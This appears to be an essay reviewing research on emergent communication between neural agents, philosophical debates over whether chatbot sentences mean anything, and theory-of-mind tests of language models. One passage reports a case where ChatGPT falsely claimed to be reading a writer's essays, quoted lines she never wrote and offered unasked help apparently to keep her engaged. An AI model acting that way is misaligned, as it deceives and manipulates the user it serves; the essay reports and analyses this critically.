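1. The program picks photographs of two different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and makes one the target. An image-recognition network turns each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, which is all that the agents receive.
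2. The sender gets both lists, with the target always first. It calculates a probability for each of 100 symbols, and the program draws one symbol according to those probabilities.
3. The receiver gets the symbol and the two lists in random order. It calculates a probability for each photograph, and the program draws its choice in the same way.
4. If the receiver chooses the target, both agents earn a reward of 1.
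5. A learning rule adjusts the connections in both networks to make rewarded choices more probable.

At first the symbols are arbitrary and the receiver is right about half the time. Small chance imbalances then grow into a code, as they do among Skyrms's players, but through the learning rule instead of selection. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained 100 pairs of networks from different random settings, and 96 earned an average reward of at least 80%, the standard for success. Neither network in a pair was built with a component for representing the other.

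### Symbols that also work for noise

Lazaridou and colleagues found the evidence that these symbols stand for beavers and bayonets inconclusive, so they designed a harder game in which the sender and receiver see different photographs of the same two kinds of thing. The agents then can't rely on the details of a particular picture. Only 19 of Bouchacourt and Baroni's 100 pairs of agents learned this game.

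Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested agents from both games on lists of random numbers, which depict nothing. The table shows how often the receiver chose the target. Guessing would give 50%.

| Agents trained on | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The sender and receiver had come to sort images in nearly the same way, but not as a person would. For example, two pictures of avocados started out with a similarity of 0.82, which fell to −0.27 inside the sender. The similarity between pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents had learned nothing about the kinds of object in the pictures.

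That goes slightly too far. Agents that saw different photographs still succeeded 83% of the time, so their symbols must have carried some information about features that pictures of the same kind of thing share, such as texture. But the noise result does show that the code could work on images that contained no recognizable objects, such as beavers or bayonets.

Bouchacourt and Baroni suggest that a symbol expresses a comparison between the two inputs, perhaps "the one with more of feature F", instead of a description of the target. Their evidence is that swapping the target changed the sender's preferred symbol for over 99% of noise pairs. However, any successful code must use different symbols for the two possible targets, whether those symbols express comparisons or descriptions. A better test would keep the target and change the other input.

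If the comparison reading is right, a symbol sent for noise can be true, because one list of random numbers may well have more of feature F than another, whereas a symbol that meant "beaver" would be false for every noise pair. As with honeybees that dance for dishes of syrup, whether the signal is true depends on what we take it to mean. The reward is the same on either reading, so we can't work out what a symbol means from a high score.

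Later researchers found the same effect with other photographs. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) reports that agents did about as well on noise as on pairs of pictures that differ only in what they depict. The task may partly explain this. In *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024), similar inputs were more likely to get similar messages when the receiver had to reconstruct the target than when it had to pick the target out of a set of options. This makes sense, since a receiver that only has to tell two pictures apart can use any difference between them.

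### Messages that no receiver uses

In the photograph game, the receiver can beat chance only by using the symbol. When agents have other information, they may send informative messages that make no difference. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, therefore distinguished two things that researchers had often run together:

- **Positive signalling:** an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does.
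- **Positive listening:** another agent's message changes what the receiver does, compared with no message.

In one experiment, pairs of agents trained on games in which each agent's payoff depended on what both did. The payoffs changed at random every round, and both agents could see all of them. The agents exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. Their messages seemed to announce what they were about to do. In the smallest games, messages scored 0.20 on a measure of how well they predicted the sender's next act, compared with 0.001 for random messages.

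Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents while replacing every message with a random one before it arrived, so the original could not influence the receiver. The measure was still 0.20. When they altered the messages sent to the ordinary agents, the change had almost no effect on the receiver's act in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

The messages were informative because each network calculated its act and its message from the same internal layer, which learned to sort situations by the act they called for. Messages based on that layer therefore reflected the act, and the measure was 0.17 even when the learning rule never adjusted the part that produced them. It fell to 0.03 when Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for acts and messages. The receivers had little use for the messages because they could already predict the other agent's act from the payoffs.

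These messages have informational content but no value. They also have no functional content, because that requires the receiver to respond differently to different messages. They are not really signals, because they don't exist for their effect on anyone.

By contrast, *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which agents hunt prey on a grid and one agent is blind by design. Another agent finds the prey and broadcasts a message, and on the next step the blind agent turns round and heads towards the prey. The message matters because the blind agent can't see the prey.

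Lowe and colleagues consider it good evidence of communication if agents trained from scratch with a message channel get more reward than agents trained from scratch without one. Switching the channel off after training is a poor test, because a network may fail when its usual input disappears, even if that input carried no information.

The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) defines positive listening more loosely, to include receivers that process a message and then disregard it. A bus driver who hears three rings, checks his mirror and stops anyway has listened. This kind of listening is harder to detect in a network, because researchers can't rely on what the network does next.

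### Opposite codes that both work

Two agents may use their signals differently even when receivers use every message and earn the full reward. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), agents play a game in which the sender sees a red or green light and the receiver opens or closes a switch. Each light requires a different act, but nobody tells the agents which. The sender never sees what the receiver does, the receiver never sees the light, and both learn only whether the round succeeded. Agents play both roles and keep separate records of what has worked in each.

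In 1,000 runs with two agents, the pairs all learned to succeed every time. In about 40% of runs, the receiver always did what the sender would have done on receiving the same signal. In another 40%, it never did. Suppose red calls for opening the switch. An example of the second outcome would be:

| | Red light | Green light |
|---|---|---|
| A sends | "ba" | "ku" |
| B sends | "ku" | "ba" |

B opens the switch when it receives "ba", and A opens it when it receives "ku". Every round succeeds, although A would close the switch if it received "ba".

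"Ba" means a red light when agent A sends it and a green light when agent B does. Kondylidis and colleagues say that in such cases the receiver doesn't meet the sender's intent, but by "intent" they mean only what the sender would have done in the receiver's place. B responds to A's "ba" in the way that has always earned a reward, so it seems more accurate to say that the agents have two one-way codes than that they misunderstand each other. These pairs earn as much as pairs with a single code, so the reward doesn't show whether the agents mean the same thing by their signals.

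The difference matters when a third agent joins. Pairs with opposite codes could not adapt, and the average reward across all runs was only 80% of the maximum after another 10,000 rounds. But when three agents all played with one another from the start, they almost always developed a single code. A has to respond correctly to both B and C, so B and C must send the same signals. The same is true when B or C is the receiver, so all three must use the same code for sending and responding. If B and C never play together, A can still use the opposite code from theirs, and Kondylidis and colleagues found that opposite codes returned in this case. Experiments such as those in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) draw two agents from a larger population for each interaction, which allows the agents to all play with one another.

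This argument assumes that agents can't interpret a signal differently depending on who sent it, although people can. A London hotel porter who knows that a guest is American may take her bags to the ground floor when she asks for the first floor. The agents in this experiment couldn't do the same because they had no separate records for different partners. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) observes that researchers have concentrated on what agents' messages convey about the world and have hardly studied whether agents develop signals that identify the sender.

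### Which part of a message helps

*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) applied similar tests to language models that played strategic games and sent each other numbers instead of words. These models had already learned a human language, so they were not inventing a code from scratch, but the distinction between information and use still applies. The receivers' decisions varied with other models' messages, but not with random numbers presented in the same way.

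Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separated the benefit of getting any message from the benefit of getting the right one. One copy of a small language model worked on a mathematics problem and passed its internal calculations directly to another copy. Zhang and Emu compared how accurate the receiver was when it got this message, no message, or a message about a different problem.

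On a set of 60 competition problems, the right message raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. A message about a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, so the right message's information about the problem accounted for only 6.7 points. This result comes from one run, and the margin of error for the 6.7 points is 0.4 to 12.5 points. On easier problems, the right message lowered accuracy by one point overall, while a message about a different problem lowered it by 6.2 points. The right content therefore added 5.2 points, which did not quite offset the harm of getting a message at all.

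A message can therefore be valuable for reasons that have little to do with its content, or have useful content but no value overall. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a clearer case of a receiver using content. The right message raised accuracy from 8.6% to 72.9%, while a message from another example raised it only to 9.3%. When the experimenters replaced the fact given to the sender, the receiver's answer matched the new fact in 72.9% of cases. This is strong evidence that the receiver's answer depended on the fact, but not that either model represented what the other knew.

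### Building in a model of the partner

Researchers have tried several ways to make agents take more account of the world or of each other. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) gave the listener an internal model of the scene, updated with each message, but no model of the speaker. Natasha Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing others, measured by how differently a partner would have acted after a different message. According to Lowe and colleagues, this improved performance in several settings. An agent can estimate this kind of influence by predicting behaviour, without considering what its partner believes.

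Other tasks seem to call for beliefs about beliefs. Lowe and colleagues say that players must infer what others believe in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. But an agent could instead learn which moves by its partner usually go with which cards. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes agents that recursively form beliefs about one another and choose the best response. Such agents would be explicitly designed to model each other, unlike the networks in the photograph game.

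Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, tried to get agents to interact without giving them a shared task. They simulated an experiment in which two people each move a marker around a circle and feel a buzz when it crosses the other person's marker, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that stays a set distance from the other person's marker. Both people feel a buzz when their markers meet, but only one does when a marker crosses a shadow. Human pairs spend most of their time with each other.

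In the simulation, the reward for understanding came from a small network that predicted whether the next step would bring a buzz. The reward was largest when a confident prediction was wrong, which encouraged agents to look for places that seemed predictable but could still surprise them. The reward did not make agents prefer each other, because fixed objects and shadows could also surprise them in this way.

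The researchers then tried three versions of a reward for being understood:

1. **Imitation.** An agent earned a reward for repeating a pattern of buzzes it had just felt while still, or for feeling its own pattern come back after it stopped moving.
2. **Influence and impressionability.** An agent earned a reward when the buzzes it produced became better predictors of those it felt afterwards, or the reverse. The two patterns did not have to match.
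3. **Anticipation.** The reward was the same as in the second version, but each agent's movements lagged two steps behind what it felt, so the agents had to move in advance to coordinate.

All three made the agents spend more time with each other than with the objects or shadows. The second version also helped with a task in which one agent knew which half of the circle its partner should be in and earned a reward when the partner was there. The partner earned nothing for going there and did not cooperate until both agents were also rewarded for influence and impressionability. The first agent then learned to guide it to the correct half. Performance fell when the researchers rewarded influence alone.

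### Prediction or mindreading

These rewards changed how the agents behaved, but they don't require mindreading. The separate prediction network forecasts buzzes, not what the partner knows or wants, and it contributed only to the reward that failed to bring the agents together. The successful rewards compare an agent's own movements with its own buzzes. Fernando and colleagues argue that an agent that moves too early to be reacting to its partner must have anticipated the partner's movements, at least implicitly. But anticipating movements doesn't require thinking about the partner's mind, as when two people march in step.

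On this definition, being understood depends only on how the partner behaves. An infant who corrects an adult after getting the right toy seems to want something more. The simulated agents have no reason to make such a correction, because they have nothing more to gain once the right pattern of buzzes occurs.

The circle also contains no object that both agents can interact with, so, as Fernando and colleagues point out, the agents have nothing to draw each other's attention to. The guiding task comes closer to communication, because one agent's movements lead the other to the half of the circle that only the first knows about. These movements might have the content "go to the top half". But the second agent follows because interacting with the first is itself rewarding, so the guidance may work more like bait than a request.

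A test of mindreading would have to separate a partner's beliefs from its behaviour. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a game in which one agent knows which of two boxes contains money and must help or mislead another by how it moves and answers questions. Beliefs matter more in this game than on the circle, but an agent could still learn which movements send its partner to which box. Experimenters could instead change what the partner has seen while keeping its behaviour the same, as Townrow and Krupenye did with their bonobos. Tauzin's worry about past rewards would be easier to settle with agents trained from scratch, because experimenters can record every reward and choose a test situation that no past reward could have prepared the agents for.

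## Whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything

The agents in these experiments had to develop their own signals, but a chatbot produces words that people were using long before it was built. If a user asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude to name the capital of Spain, it may output "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Most users would take this for a true English sentence with its ordinary meaning. Stone and Stojnić (2026) take this example from the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, they think the users are right, but leave aside whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital. An actor who speaks the same line on stage also utters a true sentence, without telling anybody anything.

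Text from older programs is less puzzling. When a bank's computer prints a letter about an overdraft, the words mean what they do because designers decided which facts the letter should report and how. Nobody decided this for Claude's sentence about Madrid. The language model behind a chatbot is a network trained to predict text, then trained further to favour answers that people rate highly. Its engineers don't choose its words and often can't explain them.

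### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. The other islander doesn't notice while the messages are small talk. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

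A chatbot would probably do better than the octopus, since its training texts include a lot about bears and many chatbots now learn from pictures too. But a good answer would not settle whether its sentences mean anything. *Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and a communicative intent, and the octopus doesn't intend to tell anyone about bears. If its messages seem to contain advice, the islander has read it into them.

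In 2021 Emily Bender and three colleagues made a similar case against large language models, which they called "stochastic parrots". Green objects in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that Bender and her colleagues infer too much. If nobody intends to communicate anything with a text, it has no speaker meaning, but its words may still have their usual English meanings. Anyone who denies this has to explain why sentence meaning needs an intention too.

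### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, try to explain it. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions.
2. Language models can't have those intentions.

It follows that the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

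Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Her listeners will think she means the cricket bat, yet most people would judge that what she said was false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention determined which kind of bat her sentence was about. They say intention also determines what pronouns refer to. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. If a language model produced these words, they argue, nothing would determine which of the possible meanings it had expressed.

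Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a more general argument that covers sentences that don't seem ambiguous, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and any set of them could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions select one interpretation, but something has to determine which conventions apply on a given occasion. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, so if Sita says it, what she says depends on which she intends to speak. But she can't make words mean whatever she likes, because if she is in Toronto, she has no reason to expect anyone to think of a car.

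This version of the premise requires much simpler intentions than Sperber's four nested mental states. Sita doesn't have to think about conventions or even have the concept of meaning. She implicitly intends to communicate that there is an animal in the window if her thought about the animal explains why she speaks as she does. So the objection that young children can't think about thoughts has little force here.

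The second premise rests on how language models work. Before a model processes a text, another program splits it into numbered tokens, which are common strings of characters and often not whole words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that this loses information about which units have meaning, and that "bat" gets the same number whether the text is about animals or cricket. The same kind of network can also learn from images, brain scans or protein sequences, so they doubt that it encodes that its input is language. When Sita tells a visitor which train to take, she draws on her memories of the train and the places it goes, whereas they say a model draws only on which tokens tend to follow which. They add that if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

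The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because although the word starts out with the same number in every text, the network then builds a representation that depends on the words around it. Stone and Stojnić cite studies in which these representations distinguish a word's senses. The fact that the same kind of network can process proteins also proves little, since the brain uses much the same kinds of cell for language as for vision. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still make their general argument that a model's internal states, like marks on paper, have infinitely many possible interpretations. But the same is true of the states of Sita's brain, unless something such as her past dealings with bats connects them to the world. The question is then whether anything similar connects a chatbot's words to the world.

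### Borrowing a name

One answer is that a chatbot's words have meaning because of how people have used them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start from externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. She is wrong, because Gödel proved it, but she has still said something about Peano. She can refer to him without knowing anything true about him because she picked up his name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model can refer to him in the same way, because it learned his name from texts in which people used it to talk about him.

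Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but deny that it makes intentions unnecessary. The philosopher Saul Kripke, whose account of names inspired externalism, said that anyone who learns a name from someone else must intend to use it for the same thing that person does. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives that name to a pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that if such an intention is necessary, it must be very slight, perhaps just an intention to belong to a linguistic community. They add that they know of no clear argument that models lack it.

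Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an intention to belong to a community may settle which language someone is speaking, but not which kind of bat she is talking about. They add that even a slight intention to defer to others requires a concept. Lucy acquired a concept of Peano by reading the web page, and this concept explains why she uses his name later. They claim that nothing in a language model explains its use of a name in the same way. That claim needs more support than they give it, because a model also forms an internal representation of "Peano" from texts about him, and this helps explain why it produces the name.

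Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, thinks a language model can refer to things without intending to use names as others do. Kripke required that intention to exclude cases like giving the name "Napoleon" to a pet aardvark, since people are free to stop using a name in the usual way. Language models don't have this freedom, because engineers build them to go on using words as the training texts do. Their design therefore provides the continuity that people's intentions normally provide.

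Koch first argued this in 2025, and Green raised several objections. Green doubts that models use words "in just the same way" as the people who wrote the training texts, because people don't seem to learn words by working out statistical relations between them. Models also can't see a red beach ball and call it red, and perhaps they can't apologise or warn. Finally, the theory covers only names and words for kinds of thing, and leaves out words such as "all" and "if". Koch replies that he was describing what engineers design models to do, not how the models do it. He adds that people can name things they can't see or recognise, as Lucy's case shows. These answers seem right, but they don't address the theory's limited scope.

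Koch's claim that models can't depart from earlier uses of a name also needs qualification. If a user tells a chatbot that she has an aardvark called Napoleon, it may output "Napoleon needs a bath", and that sentence doesn't concern the emperor. Koch could reply that the chatbot has adopted the user's name for her pet. But then the conversation can override the training texts, and he has to explain when it does.

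Green prefers a theory that covers every word. He borrows J. L. Austin's idea of a *phatic act*, an utterance sensitive to the grammar of its words. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing that it is a Swahili sentence with a noun and a verb, but not knowing that it means a dog is barking. His words still have that meaning. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the written sentence would contain no words. Since language models are sensitive to grammar, Green thinks that their outputs contain real words with their usual meanings. Koch replies that a phatic act also requires an intention to produce words of a particular language. If a competent speaker coughs and it sounds exactly like "go", she hasn't said "go". He adds that grammar alone can't connect a name with a person. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and somebody happens to be called that, he hasn't referred to them.

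The invented name is a good objection to a theory that relies only on grammar. The cough is less relevant because it resembles a word by accident, which isn't why a chatbot asked about Spain outputs "Madrid".

### Revising content, or appealing to the designers

Cappelen and Dever go further and change the theory of content. In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, they argue that philosophers built too much human psychology into externalism. Under their revised principle, which doesn't mention intentions, a system can denote whatever was the main causal source of a body of information it received in training. "Madrid" in Claude's output would denote the city because most of the information about Madrid in the training texts ultimately comes from the city.

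Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people share a name. If a boxer is the main source of the texts about "Muhammad", then a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. They assume that a model has only one representation of the name, but a model whose representations vary with context might avoid this problem. They also object that most effects don't represent their causes. Defenders of a theory that relies on causes alone need to answer this. Teleosemanticists do so by asking which causes explain why users keep relying on a signal.

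By 2025 Cappelen and Dever were defending a bolder view, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. If they are right, its sentences have meaning for the same reason a person's do. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what communicative intentions would be in such a system. We should be able to defend the claim that a chatbot's sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has meaning without first settling that question.

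*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the necessary intentions are found in the designers instead. On this view, Koch is wrong to think that a model joins the chain of people who have used a name, because the model treats their texts only as evidence of which words follow which, just as someone could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books assert. But the model's outputs have meaning because its designers intended to build something that gives true and relevant answers. Similarly, a thermostat can display a true temperature although it intends nothing. If lightning assembled an exact copy of ChatGPT by chance, the copy would produce the same strings, but they would be neither true nor false.

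The comparison with counting is too simple, since the paper itself holds that a model which predicts text this well has implicitly absorbed a semantics and a conception of the world. It is also unclear whether the designers have to aim at truth. If pranksters trained a chatbot to get every capital wrong, its sentence "Lisbon is the capital of Spain" would surely be false rather than meaningless. Their intention that it produce English would be enough to give the sentence meaning. The thermostat's designers also decided what each number on the display would stand for, whereas nobody decided what each of a chatbot's sentences would mean. However, designers can intend a whole class of words to refer in the usual way. The people who write a bank's form letters have never met most of its customers, yet "you" refers to whoever receives the letter.

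### Meaning without intention

Stone and Stojnić argue that even a person's sentence can have a meaning the speaker didn't intend. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but accidentally says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She loses the point because her sentence is about rats and is false, even though she never intended to mention rats.

They explain such slips by how people produce speech. When the contestant thinks of cats, her brain activates an entry for "cat" in a mental store of words. The activation spreads to related entries, and sometimes the wrong one becomes the most active and controls what she says. The selected entry determines which word she has uttered, and it is an entry for that word because a chain of earlier speakers links it to the word's first use. The tennis "racket", for example, comes through French from an Arabic word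 for the palm of the hand, while the "racket" that means a loud noise has a separate origin in English.

Stone and Stojnić think that language models do something similar enough. In training, a model has to predict words like "serve" near some occurrences of "racket" and words like "din" near others, so it comes to represent the two uses of "racket" differently. When it later produces "racket", one of these representations is active and helps determine what follows. By contrast, if waves happened to leave the shape of the word "Spain" on a beach, nothing would have selected a word.

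An English word produced by a system gets its meaning from convention. The system need not be a party to the convention, as long as its designers have made it conform. Similarly, a chess program's outputs count as chess moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

Sita's bat fits this account and the opposing one equally well. She was thinking of an animal, so she selected the entry for the animal, and her sentence was false. The quiz is a better test because the contestant's intention and the selected word differ. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reasonably reply that the contestant at least intended to speak English, and that a slip has a meaning only because it occurs during an intentional activity. But they would then be conceding that a particular sentence can have a meaning nobody intended, provided that something makes it a sentence of English. Training on English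 texts could do that for a chatbot's sentences.

Pronouns are harder, because convention doesn't give "she" a fixed referent. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language also determine what a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to what Phil did, and to Stanley if the sentence compares two things that happened to Stanley. Such rules seem to hold even when they produce nonsense. Readers find "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" odd, because the parallel structure makes "her" refer to Reagan. If readers just looked for what the writer probably intended, they would easily settle on Thatcher.

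Even if this is right, when a model outputs the sentence about Phil, the rules don't determine whether Liz was reacting to him. Stone and Stojnić could say that the model has selected one of the two structures, as it selects one of the two senses of "racket", but they cite no comparable evidence for this. Green accepts that in some cases there is no fact of the matter, just as people are sometimes ambiguous without knowing it. This would leave some of a chatbot's sentences without a definite meaning, but it wouldn't affect the one about Madrid.

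### The essays that ChatGPT had not opened

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation with ChatGPT that Stone and Stojnić analyse. She wanted help choosing which of her essays to mention to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were best, it said it would read them as an editor would. She sent a link, and it called the essay "stunning" without having retrieved the text. She asked whether it was really reading her work, since it hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. It replied that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written. Later it said the website Substack had blocked its access, and implied, again falsely, that it had read her essays on another site, Medium.

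Stone and Stojnić point out that anyone who calls these replies false is already assuming that they mean something. "I am actually reading them—every word" is false because in English it means that the speaker is reading certain texts, and ChatGPT was not. Researchers who count how often chatbots invent sources make the same assumption, and so do companies that want their chatbots to be honest.

The conversation also shows more clearly than the sentence about Madrid how the accounts of meaning differ. In "I am actually reading them", the word "them" refers to Guinzburg's essays. Koch's theory can explain how "Madonna" refers to the singer through a chain of earlier uses, but no such chain connects "them" with these essays. ChatGPT's designers didn't have the essays in mind either, though they may have intended its pronouns to work as pronouns normally do. Stone and Stojnić can explain the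 reference directly, because on their account "them" picks out the most prominent plural thing in the conversation so far. ChatGPT needn't have opened the essays or intended to refer to them.

They also show why it is unhelpful to attribute the failure to missing intentions. If a chatbot's pronouns had no referents because it lacked the intention to refer, its designers could solve that problem by making it avoid pronouns. Instead of saying that it hadn't mentioned certain references "because I never saw them", it would repeat the whole phrase in place of "them", but the conversation would be just as bad.

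A sentence can be meaningful, and even true, yet may have no value to the user. ChatGPT offered, unasked, to help Guinzburg write the letter to the agent. Stone and Stojnić see this as a way of keeping her talking, and it would be manipulative even if the offer were genuine. The journalist Ezra Klein reported that GPT-5 found him almost a dozen real children's camps, and that he enrolled his children in one. The word "essay" in Guinzburg's conversation and the word "camp" in Klein's both have their ordinary meanings, but only Klein was better off.

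### Whether readers supply the meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still explain why people call ChatGPT's replies false. They compare the replies to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like "A bat is stuck in the window". Someone who finds the trail can't help reading it, but will agree on reflection that it has no meaning. While reading it, she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it. They call what she gets from this pretence *ersatz meaning*, and think that chatbots' outputs have it too. Guinzburg can therefore complain that the replies are false on their natural interpretation without granting that they have a meaning of their own.

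The complaint doesn't prove that the outputs have meaning, since people can also call the words in the sand false if the window turns out to be empty. Stone and Stojnić answer that if readers supply the meaning here, one could say the same about human speech. They imagine a doctor who means to remind his child about a school test but sends the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse, who carries out a medical test at four. The doctor never intended to tell the nurse anything, yet it would be strange to say she only pretended the message meant something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the doctor, unlike a chatbot, did intend to communicate with somebody.

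They have more difficulty explaining how people learn from chatbots. They suggest that readers should choose the interpretation from which they can expect to learn most. If a chatbot names the bat as a mammal that can fly, for example, readers should assume it means the animal. But people can learn a great deal about capital cities by reading a chatbot's outputs as English, whereas nobody could learn about windows by reading ant trails that way. Claude outputs "Madrid" because the people who wrote its training texts used that word for the capital of Spain. The English interpretation therefore explains the chatbot's output, but it explains nothing about the ant's trail.

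Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend a related view that models' outputs derive their meaning from human texts, much as a photocopy derives its meaning from the original book. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about photocopies but deny that models preserve meaning. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical patterns as English texts, a model trained on them would be identical to one trained on English and produce the same outputs. The meaning of the training texts therefore seems to make no difference to what a model does.

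An externalist can accept this and say that the second model's words would mean what they mean in English*, because the model learned them from English*. The example is also less realistic than it sounds. People write "Madrid" near "Spain" because Madrid is in Spain. If the words meant something else, people would have reasons to write them near different words, and the statistics would change.

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks that disputes like this depend less on how chatbots work than on what each theory requires for meaning. A strict follower of Grice may say that an absent-mindedly scribbled note reading "It's raining" means nothing, yet a passer-by can still read it and take an umbrella. Leighton recommends asking whether a requirement helps to explain what people do with chatbots' outputs, and finds that Gricean intentions don't. Such intentions may well matter to whether a chatbot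 tells anyone anything, but users can check "Madrid is the capital of Spain", infer from it that Madrid is in Spain, and correct it if it is wrong, without settling whether Claude intended to inform them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye may call the sentence's meaning ersatz, but the only thing it clearly lacks is an intention behind it, and they can't assume that sentence meaning needs one, because that is what they set out to prove.

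## Whether language models understand what a user means

People who write to a chatbot usually mean something by their sentences, even if the chatbot means nothing by its own. A user who writes that she has just finished building a birdhouse may want congratulations or criticism. If she wants congratulations and the chatbot congratulates her, it has responded suitably. But it may have done so without representing what she wanted, just as a bus driver may have learned to drive on after three rings without thinking about the conductor.

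A suitable reply is weak evidence of understanding. With language models, researchers can also look for a representation of the user's intention in the network's internal activity, and change that activity to see whether the reply changes.

### False-belief stories

In 2023 and 2024, researchers mostly tested models with false-belief stories like those psychologists give to children. Michal Kosinski gave such stories to 11 models. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, so that the models couldn't have memorised them.

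In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, but she reads the label. GPT-3.5, an earlier model, correctly completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate". In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the story so that Sam had no reason to believe the bag held chocolate.

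| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and labelled it herself | 87% |

In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box, and then both men return. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, although Mark moved it himself.

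Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a good average. If a machine gets 100 simple multiplications right but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. Kosinski had argued that either models that pass the tests can represent beliefs, or the tests are invalid for children too. Ullman rejected this dilemma because a test can be informative about people but not about machines if the two are likely to reach their answers in different ways.

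However, some of the failures may concern common sense rather than belief. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story about the transparent container a little at a time. They found that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model could miss this and still work out what Sam believes once the story makes clear what she has recognised.

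In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did badly at detecting faux pas. Follow-up tests suggested that it made the right inferences but tended not to commit to a conclusion. Meta's Llama 2 beat people on the faux pas test, possibly just because it tended to attribute ignorance to the characters.

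GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models would do. *Understanding Large Language Models*, from July 2026, still presents the successes alongside Ullman's objection. Higher scores alone wouldn't settle the dispute, because false-belief stories are so well known that models may learn to solve them from their training texts.

### Answers that track the question

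A model that understands a question should give the same answer however the user words it, and a different answer when the user wants to know something else. Kunievsky and Evans (2026) measured whether models do this in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*. They wrote estimation questions about subjects such as travel and personal finance, and made 12 versions of each by changing details such as an income. To vary the wording, they translated the questions through several languages and back into English. Five models from the Llama and Gemma families gave almost 1.8 million answers in all.

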